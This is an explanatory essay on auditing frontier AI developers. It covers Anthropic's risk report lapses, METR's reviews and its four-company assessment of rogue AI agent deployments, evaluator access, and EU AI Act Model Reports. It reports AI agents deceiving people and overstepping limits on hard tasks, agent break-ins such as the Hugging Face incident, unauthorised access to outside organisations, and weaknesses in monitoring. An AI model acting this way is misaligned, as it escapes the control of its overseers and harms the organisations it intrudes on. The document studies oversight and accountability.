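The most damaging disclosure was that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous biological content, switched off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted 11 months and led Anthropic to downgrade its February verdict. The filters may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on. Anthropic's mistake was leaving out one route to the models, as in the earlier example of employees with unfiltered access.

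Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists sections of Anthropic's report on other lapses. These sections cover unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and training that exposed a model's written reasoning to the grader. Exposing reasoning to the grader can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

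These admissions support Karnofsky's case for reports, since a company that only had to declare which thresholds its models had crossed could have kept quiet about the contractors. They also support his critics, because readers of the February report had no way of knowing that the verdict on biological weapons was too favourable until Anthropic told them.

### What outsiders made of it

METR reviewed two of the three threat models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR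 questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR had much better access for its 5 November review of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

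Alongside this review, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

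The estimate is at the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. METR's range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the true figure could also be well below double. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

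The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress. That depends on whether a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, will get in the way. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so although METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, readers can't check evidence that would help settle the question. If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would have to get an external review of any risk report with redactions this significant. That requirement doesn't apply until Anthropic itself concludes that its models have crossed the threshold, even if many outsiders think they have.

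The reviews also came late. When an external review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, but METR published these two about nine and twelve weeks after the report. More access may speed up future reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team is six people with company hardware and office space, who may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact a few kinds of information, including customer data and some details of how its models are built. By then, METR had also used non-public information in its own risk report on four companies.

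Neither of METR's August reviews covered chemical and biological weapons, the area where Anthropic had just admitted its largest failure. Anthropic has said that its other evaluators include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### Splitting a report by danger or by safeguard

Anthropic and METR split risk reports by threat model. The reader of Greenblatt's essay had guessed that they would be split by mitigation practice. Version 3.4 now expressly allows Anthropic to send each section to a different specialist, provided that some reviewer sees every part.

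This has an advantage over auditing one safeguard at a time. A reviewer who studies sabotage can consider the model's abilities, its likely behaviour and the monitoring together, and so might notice if the monitoring would miss the kind of sabotage the model is good at.

The disadvantage is that a reviewer may never check whether a safeguard is running. An auditor responsible for the biological filter could have found the contractors' gap months earlier, if the contractors' route to the models was on the list to inspect. METR had no reason to look for the gap in May, because it was reviewing a different section. Some safeguards also matter to several threat models. Good protection for the model weights, for example, keeps out thieves who want help with weapons and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. A reviewer of either threat may assume that a colleague has checked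 the protection.

Anthropic has already done some of the preparation for audits of specific safeguards. It must keep to the safeguards described in its risk report or disclose any changes, so an auditor can check each description. The policy also requires an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. That reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but the policy explicitly excludes substantive outcomes from the review. It also doesn't require an outsider to check how the safeguards operate day to day.

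An audit of this kind would have had little to check for automated research. Anthropic claimed in February that the model couldn't do enough of the work to be dangerous, so the conclusion depended on the model's abilities rather than on a safeguard such as a filter or a lock. An auditor could have recounted the survey responses and checked how Anthropic chose the people it asked. To test the claim itself, METR needed to measure how quickly the company's models were improving and estimate how much of the improvement was due to AI. A regulator that wanted the same assurance would have to pay for independent research, with access to the company's internal data, and repeat it as new models arrived.

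## METR's risk report on four companies: access, redaction and independence

Earlier in 2026, METR tried independent research of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out on 19 May. This time METR wrote the report itself, which is close to Greenblatt's ideal, but it saw only what the companies agreed to provide.

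### How METR produced the report

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) described the plan to periodically assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. Such an assessment can include models that only employees use, and it doesn't have to wait for a model release.

The pilot had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was making progress.
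2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but did not ask for their approval.

METR therefore controlled the report's conclusions, although the companies decided which of their secrets appeared in it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval.

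The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March and only one danger, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR calls this a rogue deployment. For example, an agent might start copies of itself on the company's computers and keep them working on something nobody had asked for. The assessment doesn't cover criminals who misuse a model or thieves who steal its weights.

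A regulator has to act against a particular company rather than an industry, so it would probably find the four private reports more useful than the public one.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results:

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
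| --- | --- | --- |
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and the companies' information about how they used agents | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| Motive: might they attempt such actions? | Known incidents, including some the companies reported privately, and the incentives that training created | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no flagrant attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
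| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Information about monitoring, experiments on the models' written reasoning, and a test of monitoring inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Reading the agents' reasoning was likely to work. |

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

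The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the limits of the agents' abilities, which METR expected to improve enough within months to make more robust rogue deployments substantially more plausible. The break-in at Hugging Face two months after publication only partly fits that expectation, because the agents involved don't seem to have been trying to keep themselves running.

The finding on motive partly depends on an absence of evidence. If a company hasn't looked for attempts by its agents to gain power, it has none to report to METR. An auditor could check how thoroughly each company searched its records and whether the monitoring covered all the agents. But the auditor would still need METR's kind of research to judge how the next model might behave.

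METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of 23 November, its *Updates* page listed no second round, but the page also omitted the first report, so the missing entry is weak evidence that METR has dropped the plan.

### What a regulator could miss

METR warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and gives several reasons.

A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had withdrawn at that stage, a regulator reading about the other four would have formed too favourable a view of the industry, without knowing that a company was missing. Nothing suggests that this happened. A law could prevent it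 by making participation compulsory, or at least by requiring the assessor to name every company that started.

Companies could also ask METR to remove non-public information or conceal which company it came from. METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It states that the companies redacted nothing else important to those conclusions.

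That assurance is useful to someone who wants to know how dangerous internal agents are in general, but less useful to a regulator enforcing the law at one company. If a company had left its agents unmonitored for a weekend, METR might reasonably have decided that this didn't change its overall conclusion, even though the company could have broken its own safety framework. And if METR had reported the lapse without naming the company, the regulator wouldn't know which company to inspect.

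METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It connects these decisions with its need for good working relationships with the companies, although careful authors drop weak claims anyway. The same need led METR to object to relatively few redactions. An author who checks criticism more strictly than praise will produce a report that is somewhat too favorable. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator therefore couldn't assume a company had no problems because the report mentioned none, or use the report to decide which company to inspect first.

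METR needs access to the companies' models and data, and it uses free credits from them to run tests. As one reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR does not need the companies' money, though. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its home page, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

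The Digital Services Act has almost the opposite weakness, because platforms pay their auditors, though they can't refuse an audit. An AI law could make audits compulsory and fund them with money the company doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on such payment models, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

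Regulators also need to know how far they can rely on an audit. In January 2026, four months before METR's report, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors accept less of what the company says without checking it and examine more of the company.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that last month it monitored every agent its employees used.

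- Level 1: The auditor gets limited access and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. It might stage some misbehaviour to see whether the monitor notices, but would largely have to accept the company's word that the monitor covered every agent.
- Level 2: The auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company. It could compare the list of agents with the monitoring records and interview the engineers. Somebody could still have left an agent off both lists.
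- Level 3: The auditor takes still less for granted. It might collect its own records of which agents ran, though it could not yet exclude a determined deception.
- Level 4: The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter, including a secret group of agents that appears in none of the company's records. For that it would need evidence that the company couldn't fake, perhaps from the computing hardware itself.

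Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 in the near term for the companies closest to the state of the art. They ask companies and governments to fund research into and early trials of levels 3 and 4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Until that work succeeds, a regulator has to accept some risk that a company is deceiving its auditor.

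METR's pilot probably falls between levels 1 and 2. METR assessed whole companies and used a lot of non-public information, as an auditor would at level 2. But it studied only one kind of danger, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, information security and effects on society as well. METR also relied heavily on what the companies told it. One of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the company's monitoring and security, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. METR had no comparable test of monitoring at the other three companies, and did not test OpenAI's until October.

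A higher level would give more confidence that the company is telling the truth, but it would not make the tests better at predicting what a model will do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. METR had to judge systems of several agents working together, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says in the same article that results become less reliable when evaluators move from a single model to such systems.

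### Evaluators inside the companies

The pilot depended on information that companies handed over, whereas someone who works inside a company can find out what to ask for. Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators, and Altman responded with his September pledge for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models.

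On 29 September, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR points out that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, raised the problem of independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic agreed to pay for it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits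 that would use their own money.

Negotiations over publication were difficult too. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October it announced METR's employee-level access and three tiers of evaluator:

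| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and the evaluator can dispute them publicly | None named |
| 3 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic disclosed in that chapter that it had left the filters off for contractors, so SecureBio is reviewing the company's worst known lapse but needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

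Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, it compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access, but Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish what it finds. A bank does not choose its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

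METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic doesn't count towards the pledge. Scripps News reports that McCandlish said the investigation was separate and began well before the pledge. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* page showed nothing from the embedded team, so its new right to publish had not yet been tested in public.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reports that the first phase instead covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of monitoring. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety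 agreement with four firms*. An evaluator confined to one training run can't investigate that claim, so the omission of incidents is a serious gap.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests and information about how the results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce could then examine whether OpenAI acts on bad results, which a review of the tests alone can't show.

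Neither company has settled the long-term arrangements. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model. METR can rely on donations, but if every frontier developer needs a permanent team of evaluators, somebody will have to pay for many more of them.

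### Reasons for secrecy, and what to do about them

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public, and sometimes from their evaluators.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble because the same fact may matter to a competitor and to someone assessing risk. In its November study of Anthropic, for example, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress came from the company's use of its own AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, including most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. The redacted material might well show a rival which research methods were working, but without it readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

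A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and found no redactions to comment on, but the section relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. To address this, a law would have to specify what evidence a report must include, as well as restrict redactions.

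One remedy, already used under the Digital Services Act, is to give different readers different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. METR suggested something similar in June 2025, with disclosure to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

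The public still needs some way to tell whether the missing parts matter. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope. According to Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, METR has promised that its report as an embedded evaluator will describe the scope, terms of access and other limits of its work. Similarly, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo has the right to disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

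Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each one is another target for attackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as restricting most services to approved devices, controlling which programs can run on METR's computers, and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

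Some information is too dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, a reviewer may need to know which step it helped with and what it said, but those details could also help an attacker. The public can do without them if a qualified specialist has read them and can publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive even for the specialist. The auditor would then need some assurance that the summary was accurate, especially if the company supplied the AI.

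The hardest problem is information that never gets recorded. METR acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that disclosure could give developers a reason not to look for risks. Similarly, an engineer who expects a regulator to read her messages may mention a doubt over lunch instead of writing it down where an auditor could find it.

There is little public evidence of how often this happens at AI companies, and the fear reported at OpenAI has a different source. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, keeping the files more secret would not make those employees more willing to talk.

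METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help uncover doubts that people are unwilling to put in writing. A regulator can also require certain records, as Britain does by making offshore operators write down a verifier's reservations. If a company must test for a danger and keep the results, an auditor can treat missing results as a failure.

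## The EU AI Act: safety reports sent to the regulator

METR had to negotiate for the information it read, and any of the four companies could withdraw. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to give similar information to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Several leading developers have agreed to send the Office a report on each new model. Parts of the report resemble a safety case, and other parts resemble a list of safeguards that an auditor could check one at a time.

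### Which models carry extra duties

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Developers have further duties if their models carry "systemic risk", which is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

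The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. If a model has 200 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, it needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

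which puts it above the line. With 8 trillion tokens it would need 0.96 × 10²⁵ and fall just below. The developer of a model above the line can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is just as capable.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four more duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it as someone who wanted to misuse it would;
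- assess and mitigate the systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, it has to wait until August 2027 (Hill 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

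### The Code of Practice

"Adequate" and "mitigate" are vague, so independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show they comply with the Act by following it, which takes less paperwork than other ways of showing compliance. According to the code itself, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

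Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, but they have to show in other ways that they comply.

A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company has to assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. In effect, the company does its own adequacy assessment and compliance audit.

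### What goes into a Model Report

The developer then writes a Model Report for each model it releases, or one report for several closely related models:

| Part of the report | What the developer provides | What it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | How it built the model, what the model can do, how people use it and which requests it should refuse | A system card |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to go ahead | A safety case |
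| Risk analysis | Estimates of each systemic risk, all relevant test results, and the main assumptions and uncertainties | The evidence in a risk report |
| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure in use, how it meets the code's requirements, and the limitations of the safety measures | A list of practices to audit |
| Outside reports | Any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason no evaluator took part | Evidence for either kind of document |
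| Wider changes | Developments that affect how anyone should manage the risk, such as model reasoning that people find harder to read | A risk report |

The reasons for proceeding include the top claim of a safety case, that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, much as a safety case states its scope. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to keep the biological risk acceptable might list the discovery of a jailbreak that works on nearly any request. If someone then published such a jailbreak, the AI Office would already have the developer's written acknowledgement that it invalidates the justification.

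The evidence includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples stop a developer from showing only the model's best behaviour, but five are unlikely to reveal a rare problem. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials, the chance that five samples include an example is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 200 samples, it would be about 98%. The AI Office can ask for a larger set.

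The security measures would be the easiest part to split into audits. Each developer has to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include thieves inside the company and an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. The code then gives a set of objectives, each with a measure to achieve it. For example, the developer must:

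- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model;
- encrypt these weights in storage and in transit;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to reach them;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access.

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change in its report. This makes the list more flexible than direct rules, while still giving an auditor something definite to check, such as whether the register matches the company's machines.

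The code is much vaguer about safety measures such as filters. It requires them to be "appropriate" and robust enough against attack, and lists eight kinds only as examples. An auditor could check that a filter matched the developer's description, but would have to judge whether the filter was good enough.

### When the report is due

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. It can leave out only what a country's national security laws require it to remove. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, as long as the developer immediately gives its reasons for proceeding and describes the wider changes.

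The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the developer releases the model. Under the code, the developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but the developer decides whether it is. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case.

Developers must update their reports much more often than offshore operators do. For their most capable models, they must send a new version at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. They must also update the report if something materially undermines the argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's discovery that it had left its biological filters off for contractors would probably have met this test, since it led the company to downgrade its earlier verdict. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that matters, it must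 finish the update before releasing the change.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks before release, with two exceptions.

A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't affect the risk. This exemption should mostly help developers release smaller or cheaper versions, since the next frontier model will usually score higher on something. A reference model released before the code need not have gone through the code's full assessment,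 but the developer must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies if a developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a suitable search is an open call lasting 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could offer terms that good evaluators refuse and then report that it found nobody. The code partly guards against this by requiring adequate access, time and computing power, and it suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

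An evaluator must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free to reach its own conclusions. But the developer chooses the evaluator, as platforms choose their auditors under the Digital Services Act.

These evaluators test the model and may attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. But the code doesn't require an independent check of operating effectiveness. Even for security, it calls for regular outside reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

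After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review.

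The developer has to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken its protections if published.

### What the Commission can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, it can run its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also order a developer to correct a problem or restrict a model's availability. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

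Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine without proving that a model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that it can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

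These powers let the Commission split a report into checks of specific safeguards without appointing an auditor. It can ask every developer about one safeguard and compare the answers.

### The first requests

The Commission did something close to this within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about four practices:

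- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- how they follow up outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers had not received questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty had received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The guidance could eventually give evaluators a common benchmark, as the guidelines on protecting children did for platform auditors.

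The Commission asked companies for their own descriptions of how they were doing at particular practices. If a developer writes that nobody can copy its weights, the Commission would need a security test to find out whether that is true.

The next requests came in October, when the Commission questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about its models' unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the AI Office had judged that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient.

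The Commission then asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response, according to its spokesperson, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

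In December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules or published a finding about any Model Report.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

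OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some legal experts argue that it doesn't apply. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

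On that reading, the Commission may have to wait for safeguards to fail before it can act. However, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the code, signatories should also manage risk throughout development, even though the Model Report isn't due until release.

Under the narrow reading, the safety cases OpenAI wants to write for its training runs would fall largely outside the regulator's authority. A model used only inside a company might never need a Model Report either. The Office would still learn something about such models, because a report on a released model has to describe how that model is used to develop others and what the company plans for the next six months.

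### Whether the AI Office can check the reports

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power, and to use all its powers if developers' answers are poor, up to fines and removing models from the market. Computing power matters because a developer that undercounts its training operations could stay below the 10²⁵ threshold and avoid the extra duties.

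The AI Office's small staff makes this difficult. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is probably enough people to read about ten developers' reports, but checking them is much harder. METR needed about 11 weeks of access to study one threat at Anthropic. Virkkunen acknowledges that evaluating advanced models takes more and more expertise and time.

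The Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations. It also now has more leverage over AI companies. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen had said that such access would be mandatory from August where necessary.

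The code also lets each developer set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must justify these tiers and add a safety margin. But two companies could still accept different levels of risk, and an auditor checking compliance would pass both if each followed its own criteria.

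A reasonable defence of the code's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to set one correct threshold for every model. The Office can still challenge a weak justification, because following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. A written minimum is also useful in itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. However, MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies are pushing for industry-led safety standards.

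Confidentiality helps the Office get nearly complete reports, which METR's public readers didn't get. But outsiders who see only a summary can't tell whether the Office has overlooked a bad argument. The Office could publish its conclusions about each safeguard without releasing the evidence, as METR does when it reviews a redacted report.

The reports also have to be honest, and the regulator's reaction will affect whether they are. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen suggests that companies' warnings about their own systems may be partly marketing, but says that a company shouldn't release a system it calls very dangerous. A developer that expects this response has a reason to play down the danger in its Model Report, even though her principle is hard to dispute. The Commission can fine the developer for misleading answers, but only if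 someone finds the evidence.

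## California, New York and Illinois: from published summaries to yearly compliance audits

Three American states also regulate frontier developers, but they require much less than the EU does in its Model Report. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules and short summaries of their tests. Illinois has a similar law, and from 2028 it will also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer followed its own rules.

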